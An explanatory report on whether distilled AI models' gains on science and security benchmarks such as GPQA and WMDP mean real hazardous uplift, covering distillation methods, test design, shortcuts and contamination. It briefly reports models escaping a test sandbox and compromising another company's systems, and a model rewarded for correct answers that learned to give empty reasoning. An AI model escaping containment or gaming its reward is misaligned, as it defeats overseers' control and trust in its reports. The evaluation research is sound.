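# What distillation gains on knowledge benchmarks show about hazardous real-world uplift

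## What distillation, knowledge tests and uplift are

Distillation is training one AI model on the output of another. In trace distillation, that output includes the reasoning trace, which is the step-by-step text that the stronger model writes before its final answer. The weaker model learns to produce similar text by itself. Small models trained this way often score much higher on multiple-choice tests of science and security knowledge, including tests used as proxies for knowledge of weapons and computer attacks. Whether a higher score means that a model could help someone do real harm is a separate and harder question.

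The question matters now because distilled models are common, and many are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official records and found that distillation has spread from research into mainstream industry, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Developers and governments treat this as a safety risk. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns of copied models that help with cyberattacks the original would have refused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that foreign companies can strip out security protocols when they distill models, ASIS International reported.

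### How trace distillation works

A developer gives questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves each question with the teacher's reasoning trace and answer. The developer then trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce these examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *Compress-Distill* (2026), for instance, used traces from teachers with 120 and 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to train students with roughly 0.8 to 20 billion. As a control, it also trained some students on the same data without the traces.

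The training works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The student reads the question and the teacher's text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a question $x$ and a teacher's text of $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the quantity that training tries to lower is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

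where $\pi$ is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. *LARK* (2026) states the formula in this form and adds weights for cases in which the teacher has written several solutions to one question. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the sum; at a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6. The student therefore changes most where the teacher's text surprised it.

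The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right, so a student learns the teacher's mistakes as readily as its insights unless the developer removes the bad traces first. A related problem is that a student can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. Lu (2025) cites earlier work by Gudibande and colleagues on this problem in *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines.

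Traces are more useful to a developer than answers alone because, according to OpenAI, they can contain information that the final answer leaves out. But more detail does not always help. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) points out that a trace which only states a conclusion omits the reasoning behind it, while a full derivation may give that reasoning in a form the student struggles to learn. Its method takes the student's own attempts that reached the correct answer and has another model revise them into training text.

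The amount of data used for distillation varies widely. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter open-weight model, according to The Straits Times. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a report by the AI company Anthropic that three Chinese firms had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts.

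Companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight ones, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The dispute is over adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains on another company's model without permission. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected American accusations of this in September 2026 and called distillation a neutral method that firms everywhere use, as National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* reports. Besides the commercial dispute, there is a safety concern. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body of the leading AI developers, warns that the practice can replicate a model's core capabilities "without replicating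 the corresponding safety measures".

### Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation

Two other training methods often appear alongside trace distillation, sometimes under the same name, but teach the student differently. In one of them, reinforcement learning, the student writes its own solutions and a grader marks each one right or wrong. Lu describes a student that answers "21" to an arithmetic question and learns that 21 is wrong, but not whether it did the operations in the wrong order or made an arithmetic mistake.

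Trace distillation gives far denser feedback, since the student learns from every token of the teacher's text. Its weakness is that the student sees only the situations the teacher gets into. Lu compares it to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays superb moves in positions a novice will rarely reach. A student that makes an early mistake the teacher never makes has no example to follow, and it can drift further off course with each step. Lu notes that this problem becomes acute on long sequences. The same student might therefore do well on one-line multiple-choice answers, which leave little room for drift, but badly on a task of a hundred steps.

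On-policy distillation combines the two. The student writes the text, and the teacher uses its own probabilities to score every token. This requires more access to the teacher than trace distillation does. Someone who can only read a model's replies through an online service can train a student on them, but normally cannot see the full set of probabilities behind them. Anyone can compute those probabilities if the teacher is an open-weight model.

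### What the tests contain

Tests of these models differ in how much of a real task they include. Knowledge benchmarks include the least, because they are fixed sets of questions with known answers, usually multiple choice. The best known in science is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), for which Rein and colleagues gathered 448 four-option questions from specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Blind guessing would get 25% right. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. People who had a doctorate in the field or were working towards one got 65%. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, and later models have scored much higher. A harder subset, GPQA Diamond, keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most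 non-experts did not.

GPQA covers general science. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, is closer to the hazard. It has several thousand multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. A public list of correct answers about building a weapon would be dangerous, so WMDP leaves out the most sensitive material and tests related knowledge instead, on the assumption that a model with one kind of knowledge will tend to have the other. A WMDP score is therefore only indirect evidence of hazardous knowledge, and even less direct evidence of hazardous skill.

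Security certification quizzes imitate the professional exams that IT security staff take. Their questions cover definitions, standards and the correct response to a described situation. Both people and models can pass such an exam without ever having broken into a computer.

In written protocol tests, the model drafts a laboratory procedure. In troubleshooting tests, it reads a description of a failed experiment and proposes a cause or a next step. The text is then scored by expert graders or against a marking scheme. These tests are closer to the help a scientist needs from a colleague, although nobody carries out the advice.

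Agentic tests give the model tools, such as a command line on a practice computer, and let it act over many steps. The score depends on the outcome, such as whether the model got into the practice system. Results depend a good deal on the set-up. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise among the things that change a model's performance. The inference budget, the amount of computation or text the model may use on one task, also matters.

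In trials with people, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with a model or with the internet alone, then compare what the two groups achieve. The choice of outcome matters a great deal. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a model wrote much better protocols, and another that found no significant effect from using a model on whether participants finished laboratory work.

### Capability, uplift and marginal uplift

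A capability is something a model can do, such as solving a graduate chemistry problem or finding a flaw in a program. For CSIS, a capability becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", so the danger depends on the actor and the harm in question. CSIS calls the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for an actor a gate, and describes the money, materials, skills and contacts needed to reach it as a ladder. A model provides only some of what an actor needs. For example, it can write large amounts of propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts the writer. The same model may therefore matter little to a novice who lacks most of these things and a great deal to a laboratory that lacks only one. It may instead matter more to the novice if information is all the novice lacks.

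Uplift is the size of that help: how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. Marginal uplift is the part that goes beyond what the internet and already available models provide. If $P$ is the chance that a given person completes a given task,

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{with the model}) - P(\text{with no such help}),$$

$$\text{marginal uplift} = P(\text{existing sources and the model}) - P(\text{existing sources}).$$

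A model can do well on knowledge tests and still give little practical help. Suppose a beginner whose loaves come out dense asks a model for advice. The model could pass any written exam at a baking school, including questions about the temperature that kills yeast and what gluten does. But several faults make bread dense, and a baker tells them apart by how the dough feels and how fast a fingertip dent springs back. This kind of know-how, which is hard to write down, is called tacit knowledge. The beginner didn't notice these signs and would have had trouble describing them, so the model is told only that the bread is heavy. It replies with a list of likely causes, much like the one in any recipe book, and the next loaf is dense as well.

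In an invented example, 10 of 100 beginners bake a good loaf with no guidance, 55 with the model alone, 60 with a recipe book and the web, and 62 with all of these together. The model's uplift over no guidance is 45 percentage points, but its marginal uplift over the recipe book and the web is 2. An uplift figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what the comparison group could use.

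Choosing a comparison is especially hard for distilled open-weight models. The student is usually less capable than its teacher, but it could still give a malicious user help that the teacher would withhold. The teacher's provider can refuse dangerous requests and monitor use, whereas organisations that hold a model's weights can alter or remove its safety behaviour, as Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports from a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA. But if an older open-weight model already gives the same help, the new student has little marginal uplift, however far its score has risen. To attribute a danger to distillation rather than to the model the student started from, one has to compare the student with the same model before it trained on the traces.

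### From a higher score to greater danger

The inference from a benchmark gain to a more dangerous world runs through four claims:

1. The student knows more, or reasons better, than it did before.
2. It can put this to use in a practical task.
3. Its help makes a person more able to carry out such a task.
4. That person could not have got the same help elsewhere.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A higher GPQA or WMDP score is direct evidence only for the first claim, and even that evidence is uncertain because of possible contamination, meaning that the student's training data may have included the test questions or close copies of them. Protocol tests and agentic tests are evidence about practical tasks. Trials with people are the direct evidence on whether a model makes its users more able, but they can show what a new model adds only if the comparison group has the internet and existing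 models. Officials who worry about distillation draw part of this distinction. The Kratsios memo describes products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks", and the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that the memo also says the copies do not replicate the full capabilities of American systems.

The order of the claims fits some cases better than others. In cybersecurity, a model may do most of the work itself, so the user's skill matters little, and a good result on an agentic test can be strong evidence of danger without any trial on people. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, with no human attacker directing them. In biology, someone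 still has to obtain materials and do the bench work, and a model that could never run an experiment may help that person as a good textbook does. A poor result on an agentic test is therefore weak evidence that a model gives no uplift in the laboratory.

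## How much distilled students gain on multiple-choice tests and what the score counts

Claims that distillation makes a student know more or reason better usually rest on a rise in its multiple-choice score. Published changes range from a slight drop to a gain of more than 30 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from the choice of test and baseline. Where the effect of the reasoning traces can be separated from that of other training, the traces account for a modest part of the gain.

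### Security certification questions

An early example is *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), from the security company Trend Micro. It distilled OpenAI's o1-preview into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The team gave o1-preview about 4,000 questions from CTI-Bench, a test of knowledge about cyber threats, and kept only the 2,402 solutions that reached the right answer. Because these traces came from CTI-Bench, the team evaluated the student on practice questions for the CISSP instead, a certificate for people who manage an organisation's IT security.

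The distilled student got 77.8% of these questions right, compared with 70.7% for the baseline and 80.4% for its teacher. Yu and colleagues report a 10% gain, which is relative to the baseline score. The rise is 7.1 percentage points.

Of the 7.1 points, about 2.2 came from letting the model reason before answering, 3.1 from security training that preceded the traces, and 1.8 from the traces. The original Llama model scored 70.7% when it had to answer at once and 72.9% when it could reason first. Before using any traces, the team trained the student on roughly 2.8 billion tokens of security text and several hundred example tasks, then blended the result with the original Llama. That model scored 76.0% with reasoning allowed. The published scores fit a test of about 500 questions, on which 1.8 points is nine questions, a difference that chance alone could produce.

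One way to express such a result is the performance gap recovered, the share of the score difference between the untrained student and the teacher that training closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{teacher}} - s_{\text{before}}}.$$

The same student on the same test recovered 73% of the gap when the "before" score was taken as 70.7%, and 41% when it was taken as 76.0%.

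Yu and colleagues also trained the plain Llama model on the 2,402 traces without the extra security text. It scored 75.8%, about 3 points above plain Llama reasoning without training on the traces. They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a student of the same size that learned from traces on general subjects. It scored 74.0% and wrote more than twice as much text per question. They cautiously suggest that traces from the tested field help more in that field than general ones do. However, the two students had different teachers, so this comparison cannot show whether the subject of the traces caused the difference.

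### Larger gains in newer security models

Two later projects report much bigger improvements, and each made its reasoning data differently. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026) describes CyberPal 2.0, a family of IBM student models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. The team started with about 400,000 question-and-answer pairs, usually with short answers, that it had built earlier from public security sources. It had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rewrite the answers as step-by-step explanations, using documents found by search and layouts that security experts had approved for each kind of task. So gpt-oss-120b expanded existing answers, whereas o1-preview had to solve each question itself.

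The students averaged 7 to 14 points above their baselines on nine security tests, but the gains varied widely between tests. On CyberMetric, which has 2,000 questions on security standards and practice, the 8-billion-parameter student rose from 88.5% to 89.9%, and the 20-billion-parameter student fell by about a point. Gains on CISSP questions ranged from 1 to 7 points. Every CISSP score in this comparison corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 198, so the smallest student's one-point gain is two more correct answers. The students gained 16 to 31 points on matching descriptions of known software vulnerabilities to types of weakness in a public catalogue.

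The large gains came on tests close to the training material. The training set includes paths from a graph that links entries in the public catalogues of vulnerabilities, weaknesses and attack techniques. The biggest gain, 34 points for the 14-billion-parameter student, came on a test in which the model must choose the right explanation of whether two such entries are related. A student that had learned the catalogues would do well on this test, and although that knowledge is real, anyone can look it up.

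Levi and colleagues tested which part of the data mattered by training the smallest student on different versions of it. When trained on the original short answers, the student averaged 3.4 points above the baseline. Rewriting the answers in general-purpose layouts brought the gain to 4.9 points, and expert layouts brought it to 7.5, so nearly half of the gain was available without the stronger model's rewriting. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with a different rewriter changed the result by less than half a point.

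Gpt-oss-120b, the rewriter, averaged 74.2% on the nine tests, while the students with 8, 14 and 20 billion parameters all averaged over 80%. For the 8-billion-parameter student, the gap recovered was 174%. The rewriter's ability cannot explain scores above its own. The source material, the expert layouts and the resemblance between training tasks and tests are likelier explanations.

The other project is Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, described in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Cisco had already trained on 8 billion tokens of security text. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate about two million examples with reasoning traces. Over a quarter of the examples covered security, and about a third covered mathematics and coding. They fine-tuned the model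 on these examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

The student beat Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 22 points on vulnerability matching but did slightly worse than Llama on CyberMetric and SecBench, two broad tests of security knowledge. Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct is a better comparison for the effect of the reasoning data, because Cisco made it from the same security-trained model but trained it to answer directly. The student beat it by only 5 points on vulnerability matching. After fine-tuning on the Gemini examples, the student scored 69.5%, slightly below Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct's 70.4%, so the distillation step did no better than ordinary training on this test. Reinforcement learning then raised the student's score to 75.3%.

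The table below gives a selection of these scores with their baselines, as percentages of correct answers.

| Student | Compared with | Test | Baseline | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Primus-Reasoning (8B) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, answering at once | CISSP | 70.7 | 77.8 |
| Llama-Primus-Reasoning (8B) | same model before the traces, reasoning first | CISSP | 76.0 | 77.8 |
| CyberPal 2.0 (8B) | Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | CISSP | 83.3 | 88.9 |
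| CyberPal 2.0 (8B) | Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | CyberMetric | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| CyberPal 2.0 (8B) | Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | vulnerability matching | 63.3 | 86.0 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | CyberMetric | 85.1 | 84.3 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | vulnerability matching | 53.1 | 75.3 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | sibling trained to answer directly | vulnerability matching | 70.4 | 75.3 |

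Scores from different reports are not very consistent, even on tests with the same name. Yu and colleagues measured Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at 50% on a test called SecEval, while Yang and colleagues, who used a smaller set of its questions and a different prompt, measured it at 83%. The Trend Micro team reported that their blended model beat plain Llama by 2.4 points on CTI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, but Cisco tested the same two models and found no such advantage.

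### Graduate science questions

The evidence on GPQA is thinner than the evidence on security quizzes. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, trained students of four sizes on a public set of about 17,000 reasoning traces from early 2025. Larger students scored higher on GPQA Diamond, the harder subset, with 29.8% at 1.5 billion parameters, 43.2% at 7 billion, 53.3% at 14 billion and 61.2% at 32 billion. But the paper gives no scores for the same models before training, so the gain from training can't be calculated.

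When Ding and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter student on a different collection of 114,000 traces, its GPQA score rose by only 2 points, while its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose by 14. This is consistent with traces improving multi-step working more than knowledge of scientific facts, though the two collections differ in more than size. Students trained on reworded traces that kept most of the information scored 4 to 11 points lower on GPQA, so part of the score depends on the form of the traces. Separate experiments test directly whether students learn facts or ways of reasoning from traces.

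Yang and colleagues give a more recent comparison on the full GPQA. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 25.7%, about the same as random guessing. Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning scored 28.8% after fine-tuning on the Gemini examples and 31.7% after reinforcement learning. A sibling model trained to answer directly scored 31.9%. Each score is uncertain by about 2 points, so the reasoning model improved on Llama 3.1 8B but not on its sibling. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model that Cisco tested for comparison, scored 56.5%.

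### What a correct answer can come from

A model can pick the right option because it knows the answer, because it works it out, because it rules out some of the others, or because it is lucky. A simple formula shows how hard it is to tell these apart from the score alone. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is

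$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{4s - 1}{3}.$$

If a student's score rises from 50% to 62% after distillation, the formula gives a rise in $k$ from 33% to 49%. On this reading, the student has learned the answers to about one in six of the test's questions.

The guesses may also get better, however. Let $g$ be the success rate on the questions whose answers the model does not know. Then

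$$s = k + (1-k)\,g.$$

If $k$ stays at 33% but $g$ rises from 25% to 43%, the score still reaches 62%, and the student gains 12 points without knowing any new answers. A model that can always rule out one wrong option gets a third of the unknown questions right, and one that can always rule out two gets half right. The student can therefore reach 43% by ruling out one option on some questions and two on others.

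The score gives one equation with two unknowns, so repeating the same test cannot separate $k$ from $g$. A tester needs a second measurement that depends on them differently, such as a score on the same questions without the answer options.

The formula also treats knowledge as all or nothing and ignores false beliefs. Test writers choose wrong options that tempt people who half understand a subject, and a model that picks them does worse than chance on those questions. Its true $k$ is then higher than the formula suggests. Still, the conversion is a useful correction to raw GPQA percentages. Cisco's student scored 31.7%, which corresponds to knowing about 9% of the answers, and the largest student in the antidistillation study scored 61.2%, which corresponds to about 48%.

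Elimination is partly a real skill. A chemist who rejects an option because the charges do not balance is using chemistry. But elimination requires being given a short list that contains the right answer, and a person whose experiment has failed has to think of the possible causes before ruling any out. A gain in $g$ is therefore weaker evidence than a gain in $k$ of how much a model could help with a practical problem.

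#### Longer thinking

Distilled students usually write more before answering. The Trend Micro student wrote about 240 tokens per question before training on the traces and about 730 afterwards. Some of its small gain may come from this longer reasoning, and a model can sometimes get the same benefit without new training. Letting the security-trained model reason first, instead of answering at once from five solved examples, had already raised its CISSP score by 4 points, more than twice the gain from training on the traces.

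Longer answers don't guarantee higher scores, since the generally distilled student wrote 1,540 tokens per question and scored lower. But a fair test of distillation gives the untrained model the same inference budget as the student. Levi and colleagues partly did this by turning on the Qwen baselines' reasoning mode.

#### Format and empty reasoning

A score also depends on whether the model puts its answer where the marking program looks for it. Yang and colleagues required the answer on the last line and found that one rival security model often ignored the instruction, so many of its answers were invalid. Their own student scored 9.6% on a set of questions about long documents after fine-tuning on the Gemini examples, then 54.8% after reinforcement learning. They attributed the low score to poor instruction-following rather than missing knowledge or reasoning. Any training that teaches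 a model to follow the expected format can raise its score in this way.

A correct final answer does not show that the reasoning before it was sound. In an early version of the reinforcement learning stage, the Cisco team rewarded only correct final answers. The model began to produce correct answers with empty or nonsensical reasoning, in some cases little more than the word "No", and the team had to add a penalty for this. Grading only the letter of the chosen option does not distinguish such a model from one that worked through the problem.

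#### Contamination

Contamination lets a model score well by using memorized answers, and it can happen without anyone meaning to cheat. A teacher may have been trained on the test and reproduce parts of it in its traces. A developer may generate practice questions from the same textbook or catalogue that the test writers used.

Contamination in the student's original training data raises its score both before and after distillation, so it tends to shrink the apparent gain. But contamination in the distillation traces raises only the score after distillation, so the resulting gain looks the same as one from successful distillation.

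Yu and colleagues dealt with the most obvious case by not testing on the benchmark that supplied their traces. Yang and colleagues built a new vulnerability-matching test from 3,000 recent entries, mostly published in 2025. Every model they tested scored about 3 to 12 points lower on it than on the older test. The newer entries may be harder, or the models may have remembered some of the older ones. But Cisco's student beat Llama by 23 points on the new test, compared with 22 on the old one. A gain that came mainly from memorised questions would have shrunk, so this is good evidence that the student had learned to do the matching task, although that task is still a matter of sorting written descriptions into categories.

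### Shortcuts in WMDP-Bio

Some multiple-choice questions can be answered without knowing the subject. For example, an invented question about why bread dough rises might have the options "heat", "salt", "yeast ferments sugars and releases gas, which the gluten traps" and "water". Someone who has never baked can pick the third option because it is the only one the writer seems to have taken care to make correct. In other questions, a wrong option may not fit the grammar of the question, or two options may mean the same thing, so neither can be the single correct answer. A model trained on many tests can learn these patterns and apply them to a subject it has learned nothing about.

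Shortcuts matter for WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, because people treat its score as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) studied the problem with models that should know very little of the tested material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents related to dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a short final phase. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests of knowledge and language. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the full WMDP-Bio, the level the team had set for stopping training.

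They then measured biology knowledge in two ways. One kept the multiple-choice format but used a smaller "robust" set of questions. Such a subset is meant to leave out questions that shortcuts can solve. A tester can build one by showing a model only the four options and dropping the questions it still gets right. This makes the test fairer, but a model can still compare the options and eliminate some.

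The other method, cloze scoring, takes the options out of sight. The model sees only the question. The tester then computes how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation of it, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. If answer $i$ consists of $n_i$ tokens $a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,n_i}$ and $x$ is the question, a usual version of the rule is

$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_i \; \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \log \pi(a_{i,t} \mid x, a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,t-1}).$$

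This method uses the same probabilities as the training loss for distillation. Dividing by $n_i$ keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. Blind guessing still scores 25%, but the model is given each option separately, so it cannot use the fact that one is longer or more careful than the rest. Testers have to leave out questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers.

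Filtering lowered scores on both the cloze questions and the robust multiple-choice set, but O'Brien and colleagues report chance-level scores only for the cloze form. The two formats differed most clearly when the team altered the models' internal activations to push them towards correct answers. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed in the cloze form. The team suspects that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which would explain why the intervention raised only the multiple-choice score.

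Trace distillation might have a similar effect, because many traces on multiple-choice questions go through the options and explain why each wrong one fails. A student trained on them could get better at eliminating options and score higher on WMDP-Bio without learning any biology. This is a plausible explanation if its multiple-choice score rises but its cloze score does not. If both rise, the student has probably learned more biology or become better at recalling what it had already learned.

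The comparison is imperfect because cloze scoring measures the probability a model assigns to an answer immediately after the question, and a distilled student may be able to reach the answer only after several hundred tokens of working. The student could therefore improve without its cloze score rising. A fuller test would have the student write its own answer, without seeing any options, for a grader to mark. The evidence from the filtered models is also narrow because they are small, have no instruction training, and cover one field.

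### When a multiple-choice score makes a useful screen

There is a good case that multiple-choice scores still track general ability and are cheap and easy to repeat. In the Cisco comparison, Llama 3.3 70B beat Llama 3.1 8B on all ten security tests as well as on GPQA. Yang and colleagues ran the security tests five times for each model, and scores on the tests with 2,000 or more questions mostly varied by less than a point. Good questions are expensive to write (O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for the WMDP data and tests), but anyone can then reuse them at little cost.

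A benchmark score tracks general ability best in models trained for general use. Training aimed at the tested field weakens that link, so a score is least reliable as a sign of broader ability in distilled students. Cisco's distilled student scored 75.3% on vulnerability matching, beating the 70-billion-parameter Llama's 68.4%. But it scored only 31.7% on GPQA and 43% on competition mathematics, where Llama scored 56.5% and 74%. Anyone who judged the student's overall ability by its security result would badly overrate it.

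Multiple-choice tests are still useful as a screen, a quick test that decides which models should go through more demanding ones. A screen can produce some false alarms, which only lead to an extra round of testing, but it must not miss many dangerous models. For a distilled student, a multiple-choice test works as a screen when the tester compares the student with the same model before it was trained on the traces, gives both the same prompt and inference budget, and includes some questions written after the training data. The gain also has to be larger than the noise. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a gain of 3 or 4 points on one run is weak evidence of improvement. Baseline scores must also be low enough to leave room for a gain. On CyberMetric, the newer security students' baselines were already between 85% and 90%, so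 the test could hardly register an improvement.

A large rise on fresh questions, in both cloze and multiple-choice form, is a good reason to run written protocol tests or trials with people. There is less reason to screen this way in cybersecurity, where agentic tests can measure the skill directly.

A low score gives limited reassurance. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 more biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, with the help of another model, and tested their models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A student that fails a closed-book test may therefore still use the same information when a search tool finds it. A screen for a model that will have web access needs an open-book version too.

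## Whether reasoning traces pass on knowledge or ways of reasoning

A distilled student's score can rise because the student learned facts from the teacher's text. It can also rise because the student learned to make better use of facts it already had, by splitting a question into steps, tracking intermediate results and checking an answer before settling on it.

Whether a student model learns new facts or habits of reasoning matters for judging danger. New facts let it tell users things it could not tell them before, while better reasoning helps it use what it already knows, so gains from reasoning should be limited by its existing knowledge. Ordinary benchmarks cannot separate the two because most of their questions require both knowledge and reasoning.

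### An experiment with invented facts

Tang and Yang (2026) avoided this problem in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* by inventing facts that no model could have seen. Each fact is a table of 100 entries that assigns a random digit to every pair of digits. No rule connects the entries, so a model must have memorised an entry to get it right. To apply a table to two four-digit numbers, the model looks up the pair of first digits, then the pair of second digits, and so on. In the paper's example, table 3 turns 1234 and 5678 into 9025.

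Skill, in this experiment, means combining several lookups in the right order. Write $a \circ_k b$ for the result of applying table $k$ to the numbers $a$ and $b$. The same three tables can then form a chain or a tree:

$$\text{chain: } ((a \circ_1 b)\circ_2 c)\circ_3 d \qquad\qquad \text{tree: } (a\circ_1 b)\circ_3(c\circ_2 d)$$

In the chain, each step uses the previous result. In the tree, the model has to compute $a \circ_1 b$, keep the result while it computes $c \circ_2 d$, and then return to it. The tests used longer versions with seven operations on eight numbers.

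Tang and Yang made 25 tables and fine-tuned four small open-weight models, with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, on 20 of them and on chains. The resulting starting students scored close to zero on the five held-out tables and on trees. Tang and Yang then made three teachers by further fine-tuning copies of each starting student with supervised learning. One learned the held-out tables, one trees, and one both. An unchanged copy served as a control teacher. Finally, the researchers trained the starting students with on-policy distillation.

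Distillation passed on the skill well but the facts badly. Students of the tree teacher solved 79.1% of trees whose shapes had appeared in neither the teacher's training nor their own, against 0.7% with the control teacher. Students of the teacher that knew the held-out tables answered 13.1% of single queries about them, and 0.5% of seven-step chains made only of held-out facts. The teachers scored close to 100% on the matching tests. Counting a query as solved if any of 32 attempts was right raised the students' score on single held-out facts only to 15.7%. Too little practice can't explain the poor transfer of facts, because by a rough count from the published settings, each of the 500 held-out entries came up more than 1,300 times during distillation.

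The 13.1% understates what the students learned, though. A query counts as correct only if all four digits are right, so a student that got each digit right 60% of the time would score about 13% ($0.6^4 \approx 0.13$). Guessing would get each digit right only 10% of the time. The true share of learned entries is probably lower than 60%, because a student may have learned one table well and the others hardly at all. But in one error that Tang and Yang print, the student wrote 0135 where the right answer was 8135, so it had three of the four digits. The chain score is even less informative, because one early wrong digit spoils everything after it. The students learned some facts, so the paper's title is too strong.

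A student that lacked the facts laid out every step in the proper format and carried each result forward correctly, but its values were wrong. A student that knew the facts but lacked the skill combined correct values in the wrong order. The first kind of error matters for practical help because a laboratory procedure containing it would look competent to a reader who could not check the numbers.

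### How the training objective affects facts

The poor transfer of facts came largely from one technical choice. At each token, distillation compares the teacher's probabilities $P_T$ with the student's probabilities $P_S$, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The measure is not symmetric, so there are two versions:

$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_v P_T(v)\log\frac{P_T(v)}{P_S(v)}, \qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v P_S(v)\log\frac{P_S(v)}{P_T(v)},$$

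where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. Forward KL weights each token by how likely the teacher finds it, and reverse KL by how likely the student finds it. Tang and Yang used reverse KL in their main experiment, as is standard in on-policy distillation. When they switched to forward KL, accuracy on single held-out facts rose from 11% to 54% in Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, and from 33% to 94% in Google's Gemma-2-2B. The results were almost the same whether the student or the teacher had written the text.

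The reason is that reverse KL hardly rewards a student for moving towards an answer it considers very unlikely. Differentiating the two formulas gives the strength with which one training step pushes up the score of a token $v$:

$$\text{forward: } P_T(v) - P_S(v), \qquad \text{reverse: } P_S(v)\left[\log\frac{P_T(v)}{P_S(v)} + D_{\text{reverse}}\right].$$

Suppose the teacher gives the right digit a probability of 99% and the student gives it 1%, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine digits. The push is 0.98 under forward KL and about 0.09 under reverse KL. If the student starts at 10%, which is an even guess, the figures are 0.89 and 0.61, a much smaller gap. Reverse KL is therefore at the greatest disadvantage for facts to which the student gives almost no probability, which is usual when the answer to a real question is one name among thousands.

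Tang and Yang also ran a test with real questions, using reverse KL. They trained a teacher on 809 questions about things that became public in 2026, after the student's training data ended. The teacher scored 84.6% and the student went from 11.3% to 9.6%, so it learned nothing measurable. With a mathematics teacher, the student rose from 17.4% to 23.9% on 201 competition problems, which closed about a quarter of the gap to the teacher. This gain is less certain than the lack of factual learning, because it amounts to 13 problems from a single training run and the student of the factual teacher also gained four.

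None of this shows that trace distillation fails to teach facts. Averaged over many samples of the teacher's text, minimising the trace-distillation loss is equivalent to minimising forward KL. The experiment's closest match to trace distillation is therefore forward KL on text written by the teacher, where students reached 54% and 93% on held-out facts. Finding out what traces pass on requires studying students trained on traces.

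### The behavioral hypothesis

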